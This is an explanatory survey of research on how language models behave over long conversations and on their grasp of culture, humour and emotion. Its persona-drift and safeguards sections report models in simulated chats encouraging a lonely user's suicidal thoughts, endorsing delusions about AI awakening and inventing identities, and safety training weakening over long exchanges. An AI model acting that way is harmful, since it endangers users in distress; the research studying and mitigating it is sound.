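In the real experiment, sharding lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. More able models were also more reliable when given complete instructions, but all the models were about equally unreliable when the instructions were sharded. Laban and colleagues conclude that models keep most of their ability in a long exchange but become less reliable.

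That conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, scored 0 or 100, so a model that succeeds on only two runs out of ten still has a 90th percentile of 100, which counts as perfect aptitude. If its success rate fell from ten in ten to two in ten, its aptitude would not change, but its unreliability would go from 0 to 100. The drop in average performance doesn't have this weakness, so it is the safer figure to quote.

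Whether an instruction was split at all mattered more than how many pieces it was split into. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with the complete instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight.

Laban and colleagues also tried several remedies. Having the user repeat all earlier details at every turn improved results by 15 to 20 percent, but they stayed below the single-message score. Warning the model that details would arrive gradually improved results by about 1 percent. With nearly all the randomness removed from the model's choice of words, unreliability was still about 30 points, because a small early difference between runs can still grow. The researchers advise users to ask the model to gather all the requirements into one instruction, then paste it into a new chat.

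*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) explains the loss differently. The simulated user never objects when the model makes a wrong assumption, so the model's reading of the request drifts further from what the user meant. Rewriting the user's messages to make their meaning plain recovered much of the lost performance. A real person who corrects the model might well get better results than GPT-4o mini did as the simulated user. But real users also give up, use terms loosely and sometimes never supply the missing detail, so Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem.

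Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, improved from 44.7 to 71.7 percent on sharded tasks after training that used its own single-message behaviour as the guide to good answers. So even a small model already had much of the necessary ability but failed to apply it when the request came in pieces.

### When the user changes her mind

In the sharded conversations, every message adds information and nothing the user has said becomes false, which is tidier than real conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user also revises a detail (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of anywhere in New York) or switches to a related task (booking the restaurant instead of finding one). The last message always brings the request back to the original benchmark problem,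 so the original answer key still applies.

After two added details, two revisions and two switches, GPT-5.5 fell from 99 to 80.5 percent on school maths, from 80 to 71 on database queries, from 65 to 57 on web research and from 86 to 80 on software repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on software repairs, where three other models scored zero. Loss of coherence doesn't fully explain those zeros, since GPT-5.1, for example, tended to use up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files.

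On maths, switching tasks lowered scores the most. GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent or more after two added details or two revisions, but 87.5 percent after two switches. When Tack and colleagues restated the user's current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches rose from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it scored when the request came in one message. Forgetting can't explain the remaining gap, since the text included a correct statement of the request each time, and older material in the transcript still interfered.

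*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates one kind of interference. A simulated user gives a detail, such as an order for four bags, later considers buying two instead, and then either accepts or rejects the change. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks adapted from Laban and colleagues.

| What the user does | Average accuracy (%) |
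|---|---|
| Gives the whole task in one message | 91.7 |
| Spreads it over several turns | 55.4 |
| Also asks two questions that change nothing | 51.0 |
| Also proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9 |
| Also proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4 |

Rejected proposals did the most harm, although they left the task unchanged. In 60 percent of the new errors that followed a rejection, the final answer contained the rejected item. Chen and colleagues describe this as the model treating anything mentioned as if it were in effect. The damage also accumulated. In four of the models, accuracy was 21 points lower after four rejected proposals than after none, compared with 8 points lower after four rounds of harmless clarification.

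Newer models have become better at handling code tasks that arrive in pieces, but apparently have improved little on other tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's code score fell only three points when the task came in pieces (96 to 93), while GPT-4.1's fell 24. On database queries, Luna's score fell from 94 to 43, slightly more than GPT-4.1's drop from 93 to 46. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues graded only the final answer. They suggest that recent work on coding assistants may explain the improvement on code. They also trained four smaller open models to answer a full dialogue as they would answer a clean statement of the final request, which raised average accuracy by 10.8 points.

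All these tasks have a right answer, and Laban and colleagues don't settle whether models also get lost in more open-ended conversations. A user who considers leaving her husband but decides to stay is much like the customer who considers two bags but keeps the order at four. A model might keep advising her as though she were about to leave, but we can't learn how often this happens from scores on orders and database queries.

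### Measuring persona drift inside a model

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its intended persona, which for most chatbots is a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token.

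1. They told each model to play 275 characters, among them a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five versions of its instructions, for 1,200 replies in all.
2. For each character, they averaged the activations over the replies in which an LLM judge found that the model was really playing the part.
3. They did the same for replies in which the model had no character to play.
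4. They subtracted the average of all the characters from the average of the default replies. The result is a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis.

The dot product of a reply's activations with this direction gives the reply's position on the axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near the assistant end, while ghost and bard are near the other. Position on the axis also affects behavior. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of professional experience.

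The researchers then tracked this position through conversations of up to 15 turns, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

A developer who tests a chatbot mainly on practical tasks could therefore miss the problem, and users in distress would be most exposed to it. The further a first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the next request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one simulated conversation, Llama began cautiously with a lonely user, later claimed a special bond with them, and ended by encouraging their suicidal thoughts. In another, Qwen endorsed a user's growing delusions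 about its awakening.

Position on the axis is still a crude warning sign. An angel persona and a demon persona are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Some of the movement in therapy-like conversations may just be a shift to the warmer tone that an upset person would want.

"Drift" may also be the wrong description, because the models seem to have been responding to what the user had just written, as the user's messages grew more intimate or insistent, rather than slowly deteriorating. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Practical questions brought Qwen back towards the assistant end even after a user had talked it into playing a criminal.

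Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. With h for the activations, v for the axis (scaled to length one) and τ for the minimum, the software replaces h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the minimum is 5 and a reply's position is 3, the min term in the formula is −2, so the software adds 2v and the position becomes 5. If the position is 6, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards by giving it a character. Scores on four other benchmarks, including one for emotional intelligence, did not fall overall. In replays of the troubling conversations, the models stayed supportive but pointed the user towards other people. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Lu and colleagues did not try it on any leading commercial model.

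### Long coding sessions

Coding kept models steady for 15 turns, but programmers now work with a model for hours. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands. Most sessions were software work, and the longest had 2,484 user messages.

The researchers copy the conversation up to some point, ask an unrelated question in the copy, and then discard it, so that the measurement doesn't disturb the session. They also ask the question after meaningless filler of the same length. An LLM judge rates each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounds like the standard assistant, and drift is the filler score minus the real-session score. For example, when asked for its favourite programming language, a model might say after filler that it has no preferences, but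 after a long session it might choose Python and praise how quickly it gives results.

On one representative session, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Among the models with complete measurements, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. The gap was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Summarising the older part of the session to save space, as these programs do automatically, didn't reliably remove it. Shuffled text from the session and text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be a large amount of real working material rather than the history of one collaboration. The main results rest on five questions about coding, and the full set of 25 gave smaller gaps for 22 of the 23 models.

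These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who measured models while they were helping with code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself, one of the topics that moved models furthest along the Assistant Axis. A preference for Python is harmless. The more practical problem was that, in chats without tools, the same long history led some models to write at greater length and to ignore an instruction to output only a single command. When models continued the original task, however, the history made their use of tools more accurate, probably because it contained information they needed.

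### Conversations between two models

A conversation between two language models has no human to change the subject, so it can show where a model tends to end up by itself. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They turned each reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mainly differences in manner and approach. Conversations between copies started in a shared region of the vector space, then separated as each model moved toward its own area. The same pattern appeared when the models were not assigned sides, and repeated runs of the same pairing returned to similar areas.

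One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker evidence of separation than the repeated runs. It divides the mean squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own end points. They take a value above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models in their table exceed it. But the mean squared distance between two groups includes the spread of both, so the value can't fall below 1. Two groups that coincided exactly would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that.

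When different models talked to each other, each moved towards the other's usual end state, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pull its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted theirs. Ko and Geiping also describe a case from 2025 in which Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely. In about 90 percent or more of these conversations, the copies went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded to its partner's positive tone with a slightly more positive one.

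This matters for the Assistant Axis results because the users in those conversations were also language models. If models pull one another towards particular styles, some of the drift in the philosophical conversations may come from two models reinforcing each other's style. The study used three different simulated users, which rules out a quirk of any one of them but not a habit all three share. Lu and colleagues call for repeating the study with human participants.

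### Reminding a model of its persona

One hypothesis is that models drift because instructions at the start receive a smaller share of their attention as the text after them grows. The obvious remedy is to repeat the instructions, which Leins and colleagues tested in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. In each, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four LLM judges regularly rated the student's behaviour on an 18-item clinical scale.

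Repeating the full description of the persona reduced drift by 35 to 38 percent compared with no intervention, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. Intervening only after drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule. The most effective method reduced drift by 87 percent, using another model to compare recent behaviour with the target and write a specific correction. However, that model received the item-by-item ratings from the same scale that measured success, so its corrections could address exactly what the judges would score. None of the methods removed drift completely.

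Ding and colleagues tried a single short exchange that restated the assistant's role and demonstrated the expected style of answer. This restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly every model they measured, and the effect showed no sign of wearing off in the periods they tested. Placebo exchanges suggested that much of the benefit came from a general reset of tone rather than the reminder of identity.

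### Safeguards in long chats

The most serious lapse in a long conversation is for a chatbot to stop following its developer's instruction to protect a user in danger. After cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. A rule-based bot with "suicide" on its keyword list would still give the hotline number at the two-hundredth message, but only if the user typed a word on the list.

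OpenAI has since reported progress, estimating in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in long conversations. The test used new cases based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI had also begun keeping "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 percent on suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent on harm to others.

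These figures are hard to combine because a success rate of 95 percent can't rise by half. The May test must have been harder than the October one or used a different measure of success. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates in May, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30. The company has since replaced the model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which it announced in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

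## Understanding cultural references, humour and politeness

A chatbot can remember everything a user has told it and still misunderstand her, because people leave much unsaid and rely on shared culture to convey it. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may refuse the fare and say "Be my guest this time." A foreign passenger might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would take the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

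The Iranian passenger uses three abilities, and a chatbot can have one without the others. Cultural knowledge is knowing a custom as a fact, such as that Iranian drivers may refuse a fare out of politeness. Recognition is noticing a custom, quotation or joke that nobody points out, such as the driver's polite refusal. Cultural fluency is replying as someone at home in that culture would, in this case by insisting on paying.

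### Listed references and learned ones

A rule-based chatbot could recognise only the references that its authors had listed. ELIZA's DOCTOR script treats "is" followed by "like" as a comparison, so it might answer "What is it like to be ELIZA?" with "In what way". An author could add a pattern to catch an allusion in that question, but every reference would need its own pattern, and often several, since people shorten, misquote and adapt the lines they allude to.

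A language model learns cultural references from its training text, without anyone writing a list of them. The text includes dialogue from films, reviews of those films, and jokes that play on their lines. Linking a phrase with its source makes the next word easier to predict, so training strengthens these links. Half a quotation in a user's message can then raise the probability of words connected with the source, even if that exact wording never appeared in the training text. The links are stronger for a film that thousands of people have written about than for a custom that people practise but seldom describe.

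### Dawkins's question to Claude

Dawkins (2026), in *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, describes a day of intensive conversation with Claude. At the end of the day he asked, "Claude, what is it like to be Claude?" Claude replied that it didn't know whether there was "something it is like" to be it, and mentioned what the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote about being a bat, although Dawkins's question had named neither Nagel nor bats. Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" argues that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism.

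This counts as recognition, and it is useful because the allusion bears directly on what Dawkins wanted to know. But the allusion is about as easy to recognise as any could be, since the question repeats the paper's title with one name changed. As Gleick points out, the paper was no doubt in the training text, and so were many of the books and articles that discuss it. Dawkins published only a sample of the conversation, so earlier messages may already have mentioned consciousness, or even Nagel.

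The reply also does not help settle whether Claude is conscious, because a system with no inner life that had learned from the same books would likely produce the same sentence.

A harder test would use an allusion that few people have written about, or a sentence that resembles a famous one without alluding to it. For example, a teenager who asks "What is it like to be a nurse?" wants to hear about things like night shifts and is not alluding to Thomas Nagel's paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?"

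### Everyday knowledge in different countries

Most cultural benchmarks test knowledge. *CulturalBench* (2024) has 1,696 questions about 45 regions, on subjects from food to greetings. People answered 92.4 percent correctly. Models scored between 28.7 and 61.5 percent on the harder version and did worst on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East. Those models are now old, but newer tests still find large differences in model performance between places.

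*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark of everyday knowledge, to 33 language-culture pairs. One question is when people in a region typically have dinner. At least five local speakers answered each set of questions without using search engines or language models. In one version of the test, the model writes a short answer, which has to match a local answer almost word for word. In the other, it chooses from four options, each typical of a different country or region.

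GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 percent on short answers and 92.7 percent on multiple choice. The best competing systems scored 59.5 and 94.8 percent, although the leader on short answers used the newer GPT-5.2 and looked up cultural information. Short answers also show how much the language matters:

| Place and local language | GPT-4.1 in the local language (%) | GPT-4.1 in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 |
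| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |

Prompts in French and Japanese seem to bring out local knowledge that English prompts do not. The opposite happens in Irish, so GPT-4.1 evidently has more information about Ireland than it can express in Irish. Some of the gaps come from the scoring, because word-for-word matching works badly in languages whose words take many forms. When one team had people grade its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points.

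The low averages come only from the newly collected questions. Some systems got perfect scores on parts of the original BLEnD, which has been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models on it.

These questions name the country they are about, which people rarely do in conversation. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether a model can infer the culture from vocabulary, institutions and other cues, using 2,610 everyday scenarios from 51 regions. For example, if someone asks in Chinese about flowers in late August, the model must work out which festival is near and what each flower symbolises.

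The best score was 44.5 percent, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. It can't be read as a success rate in ordinary use, because the researchers made easy scenarios harder and dropped any that every set-up solved. The same set-up scored 8 points lower when it received the scenarios in English translation, which probably removed some of the cues. This drop is more informative than the score itself, but comparisons between languages are less reliable. Japanese was among the hardest, but the volunteer who covered it was a Chinese speaker who had studied Japanese for ten years, so flaws in the questions may be part of the reason.

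A model can also know a custom but misjudge who follows it. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on how widely a norm applies. It counts separately the cases in which a model chooses a group that is too broad, too narrow or simply wrong. These errors produce stereotypes, as when a model attributes one region's habits to a whole country.

### Taarof

The taxi driver's offer is an example of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean what they say. Hosts repeat an offer after a refusal, and people play down compliments. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes a three-round ritual in which a guest refuses food, which any child raised in the culture understands. A host who took the first "no" literally might not feed a guest who was hungry.

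*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a benchmark of cultural fluency made up of 450 role-plays. Each one gives the setting, both roles and the user's opening line, and the model has to reply. Custom calls for taarof in 70 percent of the role-plays, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, a chief executive should not decline when an employee offers everyone a traditional drink from the employee's own culture. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and agreed with human judgments on 94 percent of a sample of 50.

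The researchers tested five models from 2024. They also tested three groups of eleven people, who answered 30 of the scenarios. Heritage speakers are people who learned Persian through their families outside Iran.

| Who replied | Correct where custom calls for taarof (%) | Correct where it does not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
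| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |

The models did about as well as foreigners, who also tend to take an offer at face value. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of the replies from Llama 3, a small open model, as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent did what Persian custom requires. For example, thanking the driver and keeping the money is polite in English but breaks the Persian custom. *T-FIX* (2025) reports a similar limit in a different task, where experts trusted a model to identify "please" and "thank you" but not politeness that depends on context or culture.

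*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) suggests that models do badly at taarof because most of their training text is in other languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, did no better than Llama 3. The language of the conversation made a great difference. When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent and GPT-4o gained 33 points. Deleting the statement that the scene was in Iran, which all the English versions had included, hardly affected the larger models. They apparently had much of the relevant knowledge, but mentioning Iran was not enough to make them use it. An Iranian who writes to a chatbot in English would therefore get a reply less suited to Iranian manners than one who writes in Persian.

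Training can close most of the gap. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37 to 58 percent on scenarios that call for taarof. Training on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5 percent, close to the native speakers' score. Its score on the other scenarios also rose, from 63 to 70 percent, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything.

Some correct replies were based on bad reasoning. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner because it was customary "for the man to cover the meal", although the rule about insisting applies to everyone. It did better when the user was a woman (43.6 percent) than a man (30.9 percent), perhaps because a stereotype about men happened to lead to the right answer.

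TaarofBench also scores only one reply per scenario, while real taarof takes several rounds. After insisting twice, a guest has to judge whether the host's third refusal is sincere, and a model that replies well in the first round may still get this wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that memory of a particular user will help models adapt to that person's norms, but finds little evidence so far.

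### Jokes and memes

Jokes often depend on knowledge that the listener has to supply. In one cartoon, a man and a woman are on a rooftop, and an enormous face that resembles the man's looms behind the building. The woman asks, "How much did you spend at Macy's this year?" To understand the joke, the reader has to know that Macy's, an American department store, holds a Thanksgiving parade with giant balloons.

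Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, gave models written descriptions of about 300 cartoons with their captions and asked them to explain the humour. An LLM judge checked each explanation for essential points. OpenAI's o3 included 87.5 percent of these points, but only about 60 percent of the 100 that models missed most often. The judge was somewhat lenient, so the true figures are probably lower. References were no more common among the hard points than in the whole set, which suggests that the difficulty came from how obscure a reference was or how large a leap the joke required. In one cartoon, an elf has a message from Santa that "goes way, way beyond jolly", and no model recognised this as a boss making advances towards an employee.

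Internet memes change faster and leave less of a written record. In *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,458 Chinese catchphrases, such as "treetree" for crunchy food, which comes from the way a livestreamer pronounced the Chinese word. Human raters judged explanations of 240 of them. DeepSeek-V3 gave an accurate meaning in 74 percent of ratings but an accurate origin in only 35 percent. For GPT-4o the figures were 54 and 19 percent. Quotations and puns on sound were among the hardest types. So a model, like many people who use memes, may use a catchphrase correctly without being able to identify the film or scandal it came from.

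### Familiar puns and spoiled ones

Models that score well on jokes may be recognising familiar examples rather than understanding how the jokes work. Puns are a convenient way to test this because their structure is simple. *PunGraph* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes homographic puns, which use one word in two senses, from heterographic puns, which use a word that sounds like another, as in "I bought a boat because it was for sail."

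In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) altered 200 puns in four ways so that they no longer worked. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on", they replaced "dragon" with a word of similar meaning ("wyvern"), a synonym of the hidden phrase ("prolong"), similar-sounding nonsense ("brag gone") or a random word ("tick"). Models often labelled the altered sentences as puns. GPT-4o, the best overall, correctly classified only 33 percent of the similar-sounding versions and 59 percent of the "prolong" type. On ordinary random sentences, all seven models had an accuracy of about 80 percent or higher.

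Familiar phrasing also misled the models. Many English puns follow the pattern of "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", and models tended to see a pun in any sentence built that way. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that models may reconstruct the original pun from a spoiled version, or agree too readily with the suggestion that a pun is there.

Another weakness is sound. A language model reads tokens and has to learn pronunciation indirectly from text. Su and colleagues measure how close a model's guess at the hidden word is to the pun word with

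S = 1 − d / L

where d is the number of sounds one must add, remove or change to turn one word into the other, and L is the number of sounds in the longer word. "Sail" and "sale" sound identical, so S is 1. If a model guessed "ship" instead, three changes among four sounds would give S = 0.25. Su and colleagues conclude that a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, often goes wrong by guessing words that sound too different. Part of their argument is that more of its errors fall below the cut-off for S as they raise the cut-off, which would be true of any set of errors. Zangari and Marcuzzo provide firmer evidence. Native English speakers checked 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that 50 relied on pairs of words that weren't similar enough for a pun.

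One reply to the objection is that the spoiled puns are odd test items. Someone who reads that fairy tales have a tendency to "brag gone" may well hear "drag on" and report an attempted pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that judgments about puns are subjective and that some of their examples may contain accidental puns.

The wording of the task also matters. *I See What You Did There* (2026) tests puns that combine pictures and text. When the prompt hinted that there was a pun, GPT-5.1 caught 93 percent of the puns based on sound but rejected only 38 percent of the non-puns. When it had to explain the pun, it rejected 91 percent of the non-puns but caught 79 percent of the real ones. Some of the failure therefore comes from answering a leading question too quickly.

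Other evidence suggests that models do more than remember. GPT-4o's best score on 128 newly collected puns and altered versions of them was 87 out of 100, against 93 on an older collection, using a measure that combines catching puns with avoiding false alarms. A model that relied on memory alone should have dropped much further, although some of the new puns may have resembled puns already online. Narad and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1-Zero explained cartoons better than the model it was built from, even though the additional training had covered only mathematics, science and similar problems. Since that training taught it no new jokes, better reasoning must have helped it use what it already knew. This is consistent with the results on the spoiled puns, because a model that can reason about jokes can still see them where there are none.

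### References newer than the training data

A model's training text stops at a cut-off date, so a catchphrase that appears later is absent from its weights. One that appears just before the date may be nearly absent, because people have not yet written much about it. Many tests of humour avoid this problem. The jokes in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), for example, date from 2008 to 2019, and all the models tested had training data up to at least 2023. The test measures whether a model can connect a joke with news covered in its training data, and doesn't show how the model would handle a joke about last week's news.

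Web search can fill gaps in a model's knowledge by putting current pages into the context window. In CulturALL, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 37.9 to 44.5 percent, but two Qwen models gained almost nothing or did slightly worse. Looking up information can also hurt where a model already knows the culture well. One team in the SemEval competition found that it helped with questions about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered scores for Britain and the United States.

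The model also has to recognise that a phrase might be a reference before it will search for it. "Treetree" is odd enough to prompt a search, but a new catchphrase made of ordinary words may look like a plain statement, and the model will then answer it literally without searching.

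## Recognising and responding to emotion

In Weizenbaum's 1966 dialogue, the user types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and ELIZA prints "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". The DOCTOR script lists four such words ("sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick"), and the program inserts whichever one it finds into a stock sentence. XiaoIce went further and classified the emotion in each message.

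People often leave their feelings unstated. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wife who has found out that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that he and the ex are "chatting so happily" and asks if he wants her out of the way. She is angry, but the only emotional word in her message is "happily".

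### Four branches of emotional intelligence

Most tests of emotional intelligence in language models follow a scheme that the psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey published in 1997. It divides the ability into four branches.

- Perceiving emotions means identifying them from words, faces, voices or other signs. In FACET, the benchmark that Lv and colleagues built, a speaker who is new to a big city walks in on colleagues discussing a weekend gathering, and they fall silent. The model has to pick the speaker's emotion from 62 labels, and the correct one is "loneliness".
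- Using emotions means letting them guide thought, as when a doctor explains a diagnosis more slowly because the patient is frightened. This is hard to turn into a question with a right answer. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, instead ask people who have just talked to a model whether it matched how serious the situation felt.
- Understanding emotions means knowing what causes them and how they change. In the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief is the natural answer.
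- Managing emotions means improving an emotional situation, whether one's own or someone else's. The University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* gives an example in which a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting the credit. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, resent the colleague in silence or steal an idea back. The test gives the point for talking to his superior.

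Recognising what someone feels, responding well and feeling something oneself do not always occur together. A tired nurse may see that a patient is frightened and say the right thing while feeling very little, and a close friend may share the patient's fear but say something useless. The available tests measure only recognition and response. Whether a user feels understood is a separate question, because it depends on the user as well as the reply.

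### Tests written for people

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models, which included ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, took each test ten times in separate conversations in the winter of 2024–25. Two tests cover understanding emotions, and three cover managing them. The models averaged 81 percent correct (82 according to the University of Geneva), and people averaged 56 percent.

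The human figure comes from the designers' earlier trials of the tests. Four of the five samples were made up of undergraduates, or undergraduates and university staff, and the fifth of online workers. So the models beat young adults with no special training, and we don't know how they would compare with counsellors.

Random guessing would average about 27 percent across the five tests, which is the baseline for both percentages. In the test on regulating one's own emotions, the test-taker picks two of four possible thoughts. Two of the four are helpful, and each helpful one picked earns half a point. Of the six possible pairs, one earns a full point, four earn half a point and one earns nothing, so guessing averages 50 percent. On the other tests it averages 20 or 25 percent. The models scored 54 percentage points above guessing and the people 29, so allowing for guessing makes the models'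 lead look proportionally larger.

None of the five tests covers perceiving emotions. Two belong to a larger set that includes a part on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use that part. Ordinary text chat also lacks voice and facial expressions. For models that process speech, *EmoS* (2026) counts nonverbal cues as part of perceiving emotions.

### Objections to the high scores

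A multiple-choice test lists the right answer among the wrong ones, so a model only has to recognise good advice. When someone writes to a chatbot about a stolen idea, the chatbot has to compose the advice itself, which is harder.

The questions may also have been in the models' training data, since the full question lists for three of the five tests are available online. In the second half of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, including the answer keys, and 467 people took the old and new versions. People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on the new one (a correlation of 0.46). This wouldn't happen if ChatGPT-4 had filled in the answer keys arbitrarily, so it must have had some general knowledge of emotions and not just a memory of particular questions. But it wrote the new questions straight after working through the old ones, and the researchers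 had corrected its mistakes, so some of its questions may be close variations of the originals.

The new tests were as difficult as the originals. The University of Geneva says they were also as reliable, clear and realistic, which slightly overstates the paper's findings. Schlegel and colleagues could not establish that the versions were equivalent in those respects, although the differences were small, less than a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary).

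Scores also depend on who decides which answers are correct. Experts chose the answers for one of the five tests, and theories of emotion or conflict supplied the rest. In the test on managing other people's emotions, the options represent five strategies, such as compromise and avoidance, and each strategy is correct for four of the twenty questions. FACET relies on agreement among experts, and some of its answers are debatable. In one item, you are the best man at a wedding and saw the groom behave promiscuously at his bachelor party. The bride, who is also a close friend, asks if you noticed anything. The only correct answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts that persist. Suggesting that she talk to the groom gets no credit, though many sensible people would suggest it.

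Language models have an advantage on tests scored against experts' answers, because their training text includes a great deal of psychology and published advice. A high score shows that the model knows what experts recommend, which is useful, but a particular person may want something else.

High scores may also reflect general ability more than anything specific to emotion. Paech (2023) introduced EQ-Bench, in which a model predicts how intensely a character in a dialogue feels each of several emotions. Scores on its 60 questions correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, so the two tests ranked models in nearly the same order. A later version of EQ-Bench uses an LLM judge to compare models in difficult role-plays, such as relationship conflicts.

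### Naming a feeling and replying to it

FACET tests recognition and replies separately, with 480 items in both English and Chinese. In the 300 items with a fixed answer, the model names or predicts an emotion, chooses the best response to a social dilemma, or rates a suicide risk. In the others, it answers an upset user in its own words. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares two models' replies on qualities such as empathy and natural expression, with the models' names hidden.

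These comparisons produce Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A win raises a model's rating and a loss lowers it, and the change is larger when the result is a surprise. In the chess version, A's expected share of wins against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

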